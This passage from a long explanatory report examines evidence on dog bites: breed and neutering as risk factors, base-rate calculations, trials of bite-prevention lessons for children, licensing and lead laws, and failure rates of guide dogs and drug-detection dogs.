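Gershman and colleagues found that owners kept 32% of the biting dogs and 16% of the others on a chain in the yard. To test whether owners chained dogs that were already aggressive, the researchers compared how often chained and unchained dogs had growled or snapped at visitors. Chained dogs had done so more often (53% versus 44%), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that aggression was probably not the reason for chaining. With only 83 chained dogs, the test could easily have missed a real difference. A chain also stops a frightened dog from retreating, so it could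 increase biting even in a dog with a good temperament.

All of these studies compare dogs at one point in time or after a bite, and they rely on owners' memories. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to follow puppies from birth or randomly assign owners to different training methods.

### How breed can matter so much and so little

Two genetic studies seem to contradict each other. In 2019 Evan MacLean and colleagues found that breeds' average behaviour scores, including some for aggression, were highly heritable, meaning that closely related breeds behaved alike. In 2022 Kathleen Morrill and colleagues compared owners' survey answers with their dogs' DNA and found that breed explained only a small part of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs.

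Both can be right because an average hides the variation between individuals. Suppose an aggression score has a variance of 1 between breeds and 9 within each breed. Breed then explains

1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

of the differences between individual dogs. But if researchers average 100 dogs from each breed, the variation within breeds mostly cancels out and adds only 9 ÷ 100 = 0.09 to the variance of the averages. Real breed differences now account for

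1 ÷ (1 + 0.09) = 92%

of the variation. If those differences follow the breeds' family tree, the averages will look highly heritable, although the dogs themselves have not changed.

The surveys fit this pattern. In Finland, rough collies had the highest odds of aggression, 5.4 times those of Labradors. Yet breed group explained only 2.7% of the variation in the study of 4,497 dogs, and chance alone would produce about 0.5% with so many groups. The 2.7% may be somewhat low because nearly half of the dogs were in one mixed-breed category regardless of ancestry. Inaccurate breed labels, a serious problem in bite records, could lower it further.

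A family choosing a puppy can therefore improve its odds by picking a Labrador, but someone assessing an adult dog should pay far more attention to its behaviour than to its breed. Hammond, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of behavioural tendencies between "dangerous dogs" and other domestic dog breeds*, point out that breed bans assume that aggression is highly heritable and that dogs of the same breed vary little. Morrill's results contradict the second assumption.

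Genes can matter even if breed explains little of the variation in aggression, since littermates and families within a breed can also differ genetically. Baslington-Davies and colleagues list aggressive relatives in the pedigree as a possible risk factor. Differences between breed averages can also have causes other than genes, because people choose, house and train different breeds in different ways.

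Temperament does not predict aggression well within a single breed either. In *"Reactivity to Stimuli" Is a Temperamental Factor Contributing to Canine Aggression*, temperament and background explained about 5% to 18% of the variation in owner-directed aggression, depending on the breed. The factors Lord and colleagues tested explained only 7% to 10%. Organisations that breed working dogs have tried to do better by testing puppies directly.

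### Why a good predictor flags mostly harmless dogs

The usefulness of a warning sign depends on how rare the harm is. Gershman and colleagues cite estimates that the United States had 53.5 million dogs and that dog bites caused 585,000 injuries a year that needed medical attention or restricted the victim's activity. If a different dog caused each injury, about 1.1% of dogs injured someone in a year.

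Suppose a city of 10,000 dogs flags every unneutered dog as a risk. At the national rate, 109 of its dogs will injure someone this year. By the Denver shares, the rule flags 57% of those, or 62 dogs. It also flags 29% of the other 9,891, or about 2,906. The chance that a flagged dog will injure someone this year is

62 ÷ (62 + 2,906) = 2.1%

Unflagged dogs have a 0.7% risk of injuring someone in a given year, so the rule identifies a group with about three times the risk. Even so, 98% of flagged dogs will injure nobody in that year. If the risk were the same every year, up to a fifth of flagged dogs would injure someone within ten years.

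A test that detected 80% of the dogs that will injure someone and wrongly flagged only 10% of the rest would have an odds ratio of 36, far higher than any in the surveys. It would still flag 989 harmless dogs along with 87 of the 109 biters, so 92% of its warnings would be wrong.

The numbers are far worse for severe injuries. In the table, each rule is assumed to detect the same share of dogs for every kind of harm. The hospital admissions figure comes from the CDC's *Publications on Dog Bites*, and the deaths figure comes from Gershman and colleagues.

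| Harm | American cases a year, early 1990s | Unneutered dogs flagged for each one that causes it | Dogs flagged by the better test for each one that causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury needing treatment or restricting activity | 585,000 | 48 | 12 |
| Hospital admission | 6,000 | 4,600 | 1,100 |
| Death | 20 | 1.4 million | 330,000 |

The assumption is too pessimistic for deaths, because 84% of the attacks in the American study of 256 deaths involved unneutered dogs. At that rate, the rule would flag about 930,000 dogs for each one that killed someone.

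Whether such a rule is worth using depends on what happens to the flagged dogs. It might be reasonable to ask 48 owners to mend a gate or have the dog checked for pain in order to reach one dog that would otherwise injure someone. Putting all 48 dogs down would kill 47 that were not going to injure anyone that year. The neutering rule would also miss 43% of the dogs that cause injuries, and their owners might be less careful if they thought an unflagged dog was safe.

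## Teaching people to avoid bites

Because no warning sign identifies the few dogs that will injure someone, many prevention programmes try to change how people behave around all dogs. Some teach children how to act near a dog. Others require owners to license and restrain their dogs, and hold them responsible for the dogs' behaviour. Randomised trials of the lessons have measured what children know or do, but not how often dogs bite them. There are bite counts for the rules on owners, but no randomised trials.

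### A Labrador in the playground

In the best-known trial, reported in *Preventing dog bites in children*, Chapman, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned eight Sydney primary schools to receive either a lesson called Prevent-a-Bite or no lesson, and studied 346 children aged seven and eight. In the lesson, a handler spent 30 minutes with the class and a live dog. The children learned to tell friendly, angry and frightened dogs apart, to ask the owner before patting a dog, and to leave a sleeping or eating dog alone, even one they knew. They also practised a protective posture to take if a dog knocked them over.

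Seven to ten days later, the researchers tethered a docile Labrador in the school grounds and let the children out to play. The dog's owner stood five metres away, disguised as a tradesman, while a hidden camera filmed for ten minutes. In schools that had not had the lesson, 118 of 149 children (79%) patted the dog without hesitation and tried to excite it. In schools that had, 18 of 197 (9%) patted it, and they did so furtively or after watching it for some time.

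Children in a playground copy each other, so the results from 346 children are not independent. Duperrex, Blackhall and colleagues (2009) corrected for this in *Education of children and adolescents for the prevention of dog bite injuries*, a review of the evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. They used the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if schoolmates behave no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all behave the same way. With their estimate of 0.59, the 346 children provided only as much information as about 14 independent ones. On that basis, the lesson could have cut patting by anywhere from 3% to 98%.

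This correction is too harsh. The review's published calculation pools all eight schools, so it counts the gap between taught and untaught schools, which is the effect of the lesson, as similarity among schoolmates. Removing that gap from the same figures gives a correlation of about 0.22, which means the children provide about as much information as 34 independent ones. Duperrex and colleagues also tried a value of 0.2, and the effect remained clear, with the taught children's odds of patting the dog between 1% and 22% of the other children's.

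The trial is therefore good evidence that a short lesson changes what children do near a strange dog a week later. Two of the three people who scored the video knew which schools had received the lesson, and the Delta Society of Australia, which paid for the trial, also employed three of the four researchers as consultants. Neither problem could easily produce a gap as large as the one between 9% and 79%.

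Chapman's results are much weaker evidence about bites, because most children are bitten by dogs they know. In *Familiar dogs* (2000), a letter replying to this objection, Chapman accepted that children are probably less careful with such dogs and that his results "may be optimistic". Testing children with familiar dogs would mean secretly observing dozens or hundreds of child-dog pairs, which he called daunting.

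### What children know and what they do

Most later trials measured knowledge, which is easier to test. In a Melbourne trial that Duperrex and colleagues also reviewed, 192 kindergarten children looked at photographs of ten dogs and said whether they would pat each one. Four weeks after a half-hour story with puppets, the children were more knowledgeable and more cautious, and the evidence was strongest for those whose parents had also received a brochure. But one class had dropped out, leaving only ten children in the comparison group.

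Very young children can learn to judge how a dog feels from pictures or clips. Lakestani and Donaldson (2015), in *Dog Bite Prevention*, taught three- to five-year-olds about dog behaviour, while a comparison group did an activity about wild animals. Only the children who had learned about dogs became better at this.

Knowledge does not always change behaviour, though. The Blue Dog is a computer program that takes young children through everyday scenes with a family dog. A 2012 trial by David Schwebel and colleagues compared it with fire-safety software. Children who used the Blue Dog became better at recognising risky situations but behaved no more safely with a live dog. The Sydney lesson may have worked better because the children practised with a real dog, or because they were tested so soon afterwards in the same school.

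Another problem with programs for home use is that children may not use them as instructed. Schwebel, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating a Website to Teach Children Safety with Dogs*, randomly assigned 69 children aged four and five to use a dog safety website or one about transport safety for about three weeks. Only about a third of the children assigned to the dog website used it as instructed. If the groups were equal in size, that is about a dozen children, too few to show whether the site works.

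A 2017 meta-analysis by Shen and colleagues combined nine studies of lessons for children and found a moderate improvement in knowledge, but the evidence was poor overall, according to *Pediatric patients with dog bites presenting to US children's hospitals*. The same paper describes a safety video that raised children's test scores in an emergency department. But the youngest children, who are at particularly high risk, were the least likely to pass.

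None of these trials counted bites, and Duperrex and colleagues found no trial that had. They point out that nobody knows how much careful behaviour lowers a child's risk. *Systematic review of dog bite prevention strategies* (Duncan-Sutherland, Lissaman and colleagues, 2022) later looked for studies of any kind that measured bites or aggression. It found 43, seven of them on education. Intensive teaching of adults seemed to help, but one study found that teaching children was not effective.

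A hospital in Graz, Austria, whose surgeons started a safety programme for primary schools in 2008, reports a better result. *Child safety programs for primary school children decrease the injury severity* (Kienesberger, Arneitz and colleagues, 2021) reviews injuries treated there in 2014–2018 and classes 195 of 212 bites (92%) as minor. It compares this with the same group's study from before the programme, so any change in which children came to the hospital, or in how doctors graded wounds, would look like an effect of the lessons. The patients also included children too young to have had a lesson.

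### How many children a trial would need

Bites are frequent enough to worry parents but too rare for a small trial. Suppose p₁ is the share of untaught children whom dogs bite in a year and p₂ is the share of taught children. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The bite rate among American children in 2001–2003 gives a p₁ of 0.013, and reducing it by a third gives a p₂ of about 0.0087. The trial would then need to follow about 9,000 children in each group for a year. That number depends heavily on which bites the trial counts.

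| What the trial counts | Yearly rate per 1,000 without lessons | Children needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Any bite, Trinidad | 33 | 7,000 |
| Any bite, United States, 2001–2003 | 13 | 18,000 |
| Treated bites, United States, 1994 | 6.4 | 37,000 |
| Bites reported to officials, Harris County, Texas, 2016 | 0.87 | 270,000 |
| Hospital admissions, England | 0.14 | 1.7 million |

The first row is a rough estimate from *An investigation into the prevalence of dog bites to primary school children* (Georges and Adesiyun, 2008), which found that dogs had bitten 28% of the 1,109 Trinidadian children surveyed, aged 8 to 12. The rate is calculated by assuming an even risk over ten years. The Texas rate comes from *A look at the incidence and risk factors for dog bites* and covers people of all ages. It is 5.5% of what national estimates would predict, which is why a trial that relied on official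 reports would have to be so large.

A trial would have to assign the lesson to whole schools rather than individual children, which further increases the number of children needed. Dogs mostly bite children at home, so schoolmates' risks of being bitten should be far less alike than their playground behaviour. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.01 between classmates' risks, the total rises by about a quarter, from 18,000 to 22,000 children in nearly 900 classes, compared with 16 classes in the Sydney trial.

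A one-third fall in bites may also be too optimistic. The Sydney lesson cut patting by 88%. If it cut bites by strays and strangers' dogs by the same proportion but had no effect on bites by familiar dogs, it would prevent only about 9% of bites like those in the Ohio emergency department, where unfamiliar dogs caused a tenth. A study would need nearly 300,000 children to detect that reduction.

Researchers running the trial would also need to ask parents in both groups about bites directly. The CDC's *Dog Bite* fact sheet advises children to tell an adult at once about any bite, and a lesson that taught this could increase the number of recorded bites even if it prevented some.

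### Licences and fines in Calgary

Most programmes aimed at owners combine rules with penalties, and Calgary's is the usual model. According to the RSPCA's *Taking the lead*, a dog licence there costs at least 42 Canadian dollars a year, and up to 90% of owners have bought one in recent years. Licensed dogs that stray get a free ride home. The fees pay for the animal shelter and part of enforcement. Dogs must be on a lead except where signs allow otherwise, and an owner whose dog repeatedly threatens people must hire a trainer, muzzle the dog in public and keep it in at night.

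The RSPCA, which opposes breed bans, concludes that the approach "appears to be very effective" because recorded bites fell between 2012 and 2022, but a longer series is less encouraging. The City of Calgary's *Dog owners reminded that with ownership comes responsibility* (2013) lists 58 bites that punctured the skin in 2009 and 203 in 2012, and attributes the rise to better reporting. CTV News gives the city's later figures for bites to people as 243 in 2015, 211 in 2019, 161 in 2020 and 185 in 2023. Recorded bites tripled from 2009 to 2023 but fell by about a quarter from 2015, although the earlier figures may include bites to other animals.

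The city thinks the pandemic probably caused the low counts of 2020–2022. The fall from 2015 to 2019 could be chance. Underreporting could also hide almost any real change, because the city records so few bites. At the 1994 American rate, its 1.3 million people would need treatment for about 3,900 bites a year, but the city recorded 165 bites in 2021.

Other cities provide a weak comparison. In Edmonton, also in Alberta, complaints of dog attacks in the first seven months of the year rose by 66% between 2021 and 2023, from 359 to 596, according to CTV News' *Number of dog attacks in Edmonton rise 18% year-over-year*. Calgary's bites rose by 12% over those years, but Edmonton's figures count complaints rather than bites. The survey of Canadian municipalities, *Animal control measures and their relationship to the reported incidence*, had bite figures for 22 of them. Their median was 1.9 reported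 bites per 10,000 people, compared with 1.8 in Calgary in 2012.

That survey also found more reported bites in municipalities that spent more on enforcement, probably because people there had someone to report them to. But the municipalities that issued the most tickets had far fewer reported bites than the trend predicted. Heavy fining may prevent bites, but the survey covered only 22 municipalities, so the result depends on the few that issued the most tickets.

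In New Zealand, injury claims measure harm better than reports to councils do, because a national insurer pays for accidental injuries whether or not anyone tells the council. *Study of dog control strategies* compared claims for dog injuries in 2014–2018 with the dog control measures that 47 of the country's 67 local authorities described, and found no clear relationship. A comparison between regions could easily miss a modest effect, especially if authorities with more bites try harder to prevent them.

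### Leads, muzzles and injury claims

Duncan-Sutherland and colleagues rate rules for owners above lessons for children. Fifteen of the studies they reviewed indicated that lead laws, control of strays and fines can reduce bites, while breed bans had less effect. In another study, an alcohol reduction programme was followed by significantly fewer bites. The evidence for enforcement is moderate at best, because towns usually adopt several measures together.

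In the newest British study, John Tulloch and colleagues at the University of Liverpool analysed 816 incidents that people considering a lawsuit had reported to one law firm, Slee Blackwell, between January 2017 and March 2024. According to the university's *Mental trauma succeeds 1 in 7 dog related injuries, claims data suggest*, 79% of the biting dogs were unrestrained, and 69% were with their owner. Delivery workers made up 28% of the people bitten. A quarter of those bitten needed surgery, and 15% of everyone injured was diagnosed with a mental illness as a result.

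The researchers want a law requiring leads shorter than two metres on pavements and in urban parks, except where councils allow dogs off the lead. Their figures don't show how many bites it would prevent, because nobody has counted what share of the dogs that people meet in such places are unrestrained. If half are, unrestrained dogs are 3.8 times as dangerous as restrained ones by the relative-risk formula, but if 79% are, the two are equally dangerous.

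The law would also fail to prevent most bites. Just under half happened away from homes, so if 79% of those also involved unrestrained dogs, leads could prevent at most about two-fifths of all bites. The most common place for a bite was in front of a private house (34%), and delivery workers were most often bitten when a dog came out of the front door. A gate or a closed inner door would help there. *Preventing Dog Bites* reports that bites in Detroit, too, came mostly from neighbours' dogs that had escaped from a house, yard or tether.

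These cases are not typical of bites in general, since few people sue their own family. Four-fifths of the victims did not know the dog, so the sample is little evidence about bites by family pets. The medical editorial *Dog attacks* points out that muzzling every dog in public would do little to prevent those bites.

### Relying on the person at risk

A lead or a gate protects everyone who passes, but a lesson protects only people who had it, remember it and act on it each time. If a child had ten chances a day to disturb the family dog and lapsed at the same 9% rate as the taught children did with the Labrador, the child would still disturb the dog about once a day, and whether that led to a bite would depend on the dog.

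The people most at risk are among the least able to learn how to avoid bites. Toddlers are too young for lessons, and an old person with dementia may not remember the CDC's advice to "be still like a tree" when a strange dog approaches. A courier can learn the advice but still has to walk up to the door. The owner chose the dog, knows it best and can shut it in another room, so rules for owners require the least of the people who might be bitten.

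## Guide dogs: how many fail, and why

A blind person crossing a road relies on the dog to notice danger, so guide-dog schools have to make a dog dependable before they hand it over. Most of their puppies never become guide dogs. *Predictive validity of a method for evaluating temperament* (Duffy and Serpell, 2012) gives 50–70% as the typical failure rate, based on reports from guide and service dog organisations. Blind Low Vision NZ says that about four in ten puppies born into a programme worldwide become guide dogs. Both figures are industry rules of thumb that combine schools with different standards.

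The British charity Guide Dogs breeds around 1,300 puppies a year. Caron-Lormier, Harvey and colleagues (2016), in *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs*, describe how the puppies are usually raised and trained. Staff at the breeding centre begin getting the puppy used to the world, and at eight weeks it goes to live with a volunteer. It enters kennels for basic training at about 14 months, starts advanced guiding at 18 months, and trains with its future owner at about 20 months.

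### What breeding and rearing add

An Australian school bred some of its dogs and accepted others as donated puppies or adults, which allows a rough comparison of breeding with rearing. Volunteers raised both the school-bred and the donated puppies under the school's supervision. Goddard and Beilharz (1983), in *Genetics of traits which determine the suitability of dogs as guide-dogs*, analysed records of 887 dogs that trainers had assessed between 1965 and 1976. Of the dogs the school had bred, 47% qualified, compared with 33% of the donated puppies and 19% of the donated adults.

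If suitability follows a bell curve and trainers held all three groups to the same standard, supervised rearing raised the average dog's suitability by about 0.44 standard deviations (a pass rate of 33%, up from 19%), and breeding raised it by another 0.36 (47%, up from 33%). For 90% of its dogs to pass, the school would have needed a further 1.36 standard deviations, almost four times the gain from breeding.

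Some of the apparent breeding gain may come from early handling. The puppies went to volunteers at 6 to 12 weeks old, so the donated ones had spent much of the socialisation period elsewhere. Trainers also sometimes knew where a dog came from. But the school had rejected more of the donated puppies before the assessment, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

The advantage of the school's own dogs did not grow over the years, although breeding should have kept improving them. The expected gain in one generation is a trait's heritability (the share of its variation that parents pass on) multiplied by how far the chosen parents exceed the average. Goddard and Beilharz estimated a heritability of 0.58 for nervousness, from only 249 dogs. At that heritability, parents one standard deviation calmer than average should have puppies more than half a standard deviation calmer than average.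 Goddard and Beilharz think the advantage did not grow because the school kept bringing new dogs into its breeding line. Trainers may also have become more demanding as the dogs improved.

The Seeing Eye, an American school, also breeds its own dogs and still releases almost half of them. *Prediction of assistance dog training outcomes using machine learning* (Amirhosseini, Serpell and colleagues, 2025) reports that, excluding medical releases, 49% of the school's dogs born from 2004 to 2022 graduated, 6% became breeding dogs and 45% left for behavioural reasons. Because the figures combine nearly two decades of births, they cannot show whether the school's breeding was raising the pass rate.

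A puppy raiser's experience may matter too. In *Aspects of Juvenile and Adolescent Environment Predict Aggression and Fear*, volunteers who had raised at least five guide-dog puppies had about 70% lower odds of reporting aggression towards themselves or their household than first-time raisers. But the raisers scored the puppies themselves, and an experienced raiser may not count a mild growl as aggression when a beginner would. The link between a raiser's experience and the dog's success in training was only a tendency.

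### How early a school can tell

A trained working dog costs American organisations $40,000 to $75,000 on average, and much of that is spent on dogs that fail, so schools try to spot failures early. Guiding Eyes for the Blind, in New York State, tests its puppies at about two months old and releases roughly 20% because of their behaviour, build or health. Another 3% or so leave while living with volunteers, and 7% when they come in for training, according to *Temporal consistency of behavior trait measurements in guide dogs* (Hilby, Rendahl and colleagues, 2025). That leaves about 70% of the puppies when formal training begins.

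Hilby and colleagues studied 3,969 Labradors that the school's staff had scored up to eight times on a 52-item checklist. A dog's scores agreed most closely when they came from similar tests three to six months apart. Dogs that scored well early usually kept scoring well. Dogs that scored badly either improved with extra training or left the programme, so the later scores come mostly from the better dogs, and the records cannot show how many of the rejected puppies would have grown out of their problems.

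A test that works at one school may fail at another. Guide Dogs for the Blind, an American school separate from the British charity, tried the British puppy test on 249 puppies because it had worked well in Britain. The school's paper, *Does a Standardized Test of Puppy Behavior Predict Guide Dog Success?*, reports that no part of the test predicted which puppies would become guides or breeding dogs. The schools raise and train their dogs differently, and may also reject dogs for different reasons.

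The C-BARQ questionnaire predicts which dogs will succeed somewhat better than chance. In the five organisations Duffy and Serpell studied, successful dogs scored better on 27 of 36 kinds of behaviour, and pulling hard on the lead was the best predictor of failure. Given one successful dog and one released dog, their models would pick the successful one 64% to 72% of the time. But Guiding Eyes decided not to rely on the C-BARQ, because the traits it identified were not the main reasons the school released dogs.

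The C-BARQ has no scale for distraction, which is an important gap. *Concurrent and Predictive Criterion Validity of a Puppy Behaviour Questionnaire* (Hunt, England and colleagues, 2020) compared it with a 39-question form that Guide Dogs had designed for its own puppies. Volunteers filled in both when the puppies were eight months old. Five of the nine scales on the charity's form were linked to the outcome of training, compared with two of the eight C-BARQ scales tested. Distractibility had the strongest link of the five.

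Amirhosseini and colleagues tried to improve predictions from the C-BARQ with machine learning. Their best model classified dogs as graduates, releases or breeders with up to 71% accuracy at The Seeing Eye and 80% at Canine Companions. Canine Companions, a charity that trains dogs for disabled people, had released 52% of the dogs in its sample for behavioural reasons. Always guessing the most common outcome would be correct about half the time.

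The true accuracy is probably lower. To balance the three outcomes, the team added artificial dogs by blending the scores of similar real ones, and they describe doing this before splitting the data into training and test sets. If so, many of the "breeders" in the test set were blends of dogs used to train the model, which would make them unusually easy to classify.

Even experienced trainers could not predict well which dogs would qualify. The Australian trainers spent about three weeks with each dog and then scored it on 17 traits. The scores explained 21% of the variation in which dogs qualified, but that figure includes dogs the trainers rejected at the same time as they scored them. Among the dogs they accepted, the scores explained less than 4% of the variation in later success.

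### Fear, distraction, aggression and health in training

Of the 321 eight-month-old British puppies in Hunt and colleagues' sample, 171 qualified, 90 left training for behavioural reasons, 24 left for health reasons and 33 became breeding dogs. The other three had no result yet.

| Dogs counted | Qualified | Kept for breeding | Released for behaviour | Released for health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
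| Britain, all 321 puppies | 53% | 10% | 28% | 7% |
| Britain, without health releases and unfinished dogs | 58% | 11% | 31% | Left out |
| The Seeing Eye, born 2004–2022 | 49% | 6% | 45% | Left out |

The second and third rows count dogs in the same way, so the British school did pass more of its dogs. Hunt and colleagues also calculated the success rate without the breeding dogs, which was 66% for the same puppies. All the British figures start at eight months, so they leave out earlier losses. If the school lost a fifth of its puppies before then, as Guiding Eyes does at its first test, 53% of eight-month-olds would be about 43% of births, close to the worldwide estimate of four in ten.

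Most guide dogs that fail do so because of their behaviour. Hunt and colleagues attribute 65.5% of withdrawals to behaviour in the United States, 69.5% in Japan, about 75% in Britain and 77.3% in Australia. Most of the others are for health reasons. Researchers have ranked the behavioural causes more often than they have counted the dogs withdrawn for each, but fear, distraction and aggression come up repeatedly.

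A guide dog that would never bite may still put its owner at risk if it panics when a shop shutter comes down. Trybocka (2022), in *Character assessment testing to test suitability for guide dogs*, writes that most dogs that fail can learn the tasks, but fear interferes with their work. Guide Dogs therefore tests how its dogs react to sudden noises, tunnels and open steps.

Distracted guide dogs lose focus on the route, most often because of another dog. Many friendly pets routinely do the same on walks and aren't considered failures.

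Aggression is a less common problem in guide-dog schools, partly because breeders select against it. When six Australian trainers watched the same nine dogs, they agreed well about nervousness but hardly at all about aggression, partly because the dogs showed so little of it. Trainers recorded some aggression, towards people or other dogs, in 32% of fearful dogs and 9% of the others.

### Matching a dog with an owner

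A dog that passes its training can still fail with a particular person. Lloyd, Budge and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching*, asked 50 guide-dog users in New Zealand about 118 partnerships. The users had returned 43 of the dogs before retirement age: 26 for behaviour, 14 for health and 3 because of the user's circumstances, such as a partner who did not want a dog in the house.

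Returns ended 36% of all the partnerships, or 54% of the 79 that had ended. As an estimate of how many partnerships eventually fail, 36% is too low because some of the 39 dogs still working would later go back, and users were already considering returning five of them. The 54% is too high because partnerships that fail tend to end early, so they are overrepresented among the finished ones. The partnerships had lasted 54 months on average, or about 536 years in total. That gives 8 returns per 100 partnership-years, 5 of them for behaviour.

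Of the 26 dogs returned for behaviour, only two went back mainly because they did specific guiding tasks poorly. Nine went back for their behaviour at home or in company, and six because other dogs distracted them or made them aggressive. The rest worked too little, coped badly or walked at the wrong speed.

Some of these failures come from a poor match between dog and user. Earlier users had already returned 20 of the 118 dogs to the school, and 15 of those 20 eventually worked well with someone else. Users also kept eight dogs that they considered badly matched, in some cases because they had become attached to them. A count of returned dogs therefore includes some good dogs and leaves out some poor ones.

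### Failures in service

The largest body of evidence on qualified guide dogs comes from Britain. Caron-Lormier and colleagues studied 7,770 dogs whose service ended between 1994 and 2013. Of these, 6,465 retired because of old age and 1,305, or 17%, left early because of their behaviour.

This 17% is a share of finished careers, not an annual failure rate, and most of these dogs had worked for more than eight years. It also leaves out dogs that stopped for health reasons. A second paper, *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors* (Caron-Lormier, Harvey and colleagues, 2016), added those dogs and five more behavioural withdrawals. Of the resulting 8,994 dogs, 71.9% retired, 14.5% left for behaviour and 13.5% for health.

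The second paper also gives the average working life in each group, which is enough for a yearly rate. The retired dogs worked 8.5 years each, those that left for behaviour 3.2 years and those that left for health 5.5 years. Together they worked about 65,700 dog-years, so the rate of withdrawal for behaviour was

1,310 ÷ 65,700 = 2.0% a year

The New Zealand rate for behaviour was more than twice as high as the British rate, mainly because Lloyd and colleagues counted every return, including those of dogs that went on to work for someone else. British staff did not record a withdrawal if they thought the dog could work for a different owner.

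| Main reason for withdrawal, Britain | Dogs | Per 1,000 dog-years | Median years worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about surroundings | 321 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Lack of willingness or confidence | 311 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Fear or aggression | 226 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Social behaviour | 144 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Chasing | 128 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Poor attention | 76 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Distraction | 63 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Excitability | 36 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

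The British records put dogs that left for fear or aggression in one group of 226, so at most 226 left mainly for aggression. That is fewer than one dog for every 290 years of work. A dog could leave for growling, or for fear alone, so this is not a bite rate.

Distraction is a leading reason dogs fail training, but it caused only 5% of the behavioural withdrawals in service. Schools probably remove most of the distractible dogs before they qualify, although owners may also learn to manage a dog that looks at other dogs. Schools seem to be less successful at screening out anxiety, the most common behavioural reason for withdrawal in service.

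Breeds also differed after passing the same training. Among the British dogs, 12% of the German shepherds left because of fear or aggression, compared with 2% of the Labradors. But the German shepherds were less likely than the Labradors to leave for lack of willingness or confidence.

Dogs that stay in service make mistakes too. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues interviewed 63 British owners for *She's a dog at the end of the day* (2017). The owners valued safe behaviour in traffic most and complained most about dogs that pulled. None of these studies counted how often a guide dog makes a dangerous mistake per road crossing, the failure rate that would matter most to an owner.

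### What the dropout rate proves

A strict school can have a high dropout rate and safe graduates, as the earlier example of two schools showed, but only if its dogs differ. The Australian and American schools started mainly with Labradors, golden retrievers and other breeds that people had long selected for working with humans. The schools also chose the parents and supervised the rearing, yet the dogs still differed greatly. Most of those differences were in how well the dogs suited a very demanding job, so they are weak evidence about how often breeding produces a dangerous dog.

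The effect of the rejections on the quality of the graduates is also hard to measure. About 28% of the British eight-month-olds left for behavioural reasons within roughly a year, compared with 2% of qualified dogs per year. Some of that drop must come from removing unsuitable dogs, but staff and owners probably also put up with more from a dog in service than from one in training, because withdrawing it takes away somebody's means of getting about. A proper test would place some rejected dogs with blind people and compare them with the graduates, but no school could justify that.

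The British records show that health improved more than behaviour. The charity lost 20% of its dogs' potential working life to early withdrawals in 1996, and 9% in 2005 and 2010. Losses to joint, bone and muscle problems shrank from 2000 onwards, while the share of dogs withdrawn for behaviour stayed roughly level throughout the 20 years. Breeders can X-ray a dog's hips before breeding from it, but they have to judge temperament from tests that predict poorly.

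A stricter exam might not catch many of the remaining failures. Dogs qualify at about two years old, and half of those withdrawn for anxiety about their surroundings worked until they were nearly five or older. Some may have been anxious all along without showing it. Others may have become anxious only after years of traffic and crowds, or after a bad fright. Staff could have found these dogs only by retesting them after they started work.

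## Detection and police dogs

The guide-dog studies don't measure how often a dog fails when called on to do its job, but researchers can measure something close to this in dogs that search for drugs or explosives. They hide a sample, send in a dog and its handler, and record whether the pair find it.

### How many dogs qualify

In *Traits and genotypes may predict the successful training of drug detection dogs* (2007), Maejima, Inoue-Murayama and colleagues report that about 30% of the dogs that enter training in Japan qualify. According to *Genetic dissection of behavioral traits related to successful training*, Japan's customs service got its dogs from ordinary breeders at about a year old. The programme therefore did not benefit from special breeding or rearing, both of which seem to have raised the pass rate at the Australian guide-dog school.

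The South African police breed their own German shepherds, and up to 70% used to be unsuitable. Slabbert and Odendaal (1999), in *Early prediction of adult police dog efficiency*, followed 167 puppies from eight weeks old, and 71 (43%) qualified. Some of the improvement may have come from a new unit that took over the puppies at 16 weeks. Before the unit existed, young dogs went to handlers who were also preparing older ones, and they received the least attention.

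Most of the dogs that failed did so because they were not aggressive enough, although the police had chosen their parents partly for aggression. In many cases, that lack of aggression would have been desirable in a family pet. When the dogs were nine months old, a stranger struck at each one with a rag. A dog scored 0 for hiding behind its handler and 10 for biting the rag and holding on. Of the dogs that later failed, 82% scored 4 or less, compared with 15% of those that qualified.

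Slabbert and Odendaal report that a retrieving test at eight weeks and aggression tests at six and nine months together correctly identified 91.7% of the successful dogs and 81.7% of the unsuccessful dogs. They probably swapped the two figures, since 58 of the 71 successful dogs is 81.7% and 88 of the 96 unsuccessful dogs is 91.7%. They also picked the best tests and measured their accuracy on the same puppies, so the tests would probably be less accurate on new litters.

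*Personality and performance in military working dogs* (Sinn, Gosling and Hilliard, 2010) reports that many police and detection programmes reject more than half of their candidates for behavioural reasons. Wilsson and Sundgren (1997) found that only 4.9% of 2,107 German shepherds and Labradors succeeded across a set of search tasks. A programme that passes 5% of its dogs is probably applying a very different standard from one that passes 43%, as with guide dogs.

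### Misses and false alerts

A miss is a failure to report a hidden target, and a false alert is a report of a target that isn't there. Handlers can trade one error for the other. For example, a handler who treats every hesitation by the dog as an alert will miss fewer targets but call more false alerts.

In 2014 Polish researchers published the results of 1,219 test searches by 164 police dogs. The dogs found the drugs in 87.7% of the searches, alerted in the wrong place in 5.3%, and found nothing within ten minutes in 7.0%. Cars were much harder to search than rooms, with correct alerts in 63.5% of searches around the outside of a car and 57.9% inside one. The dogs also did worse in their police examination than at the end of training.

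American teams did even worse in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (DeChant, Ford and Hall, 2020). Twenty professional teams each searched three rooms, two of which contained one hidden target each. The teams missed 17 of the 40 targets (43%), and 8 of the 20 called a false alert in the empty room. With so few teams, the true false-alert rate could be from about 19% to 64%. Local trainers supplied the targets, which ranged from marijuana to bed bugs, so some teams may have had a harder task than others.

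Handlers were probably responsible for some of the misses. When a team missed a target, the dog had sniffed at that spot an average of 9.5 seconds longer than at a similar spot nearby. The dog had apparently noticed something but had not given a signal the handler recognised.

### Why most street searches find nothing

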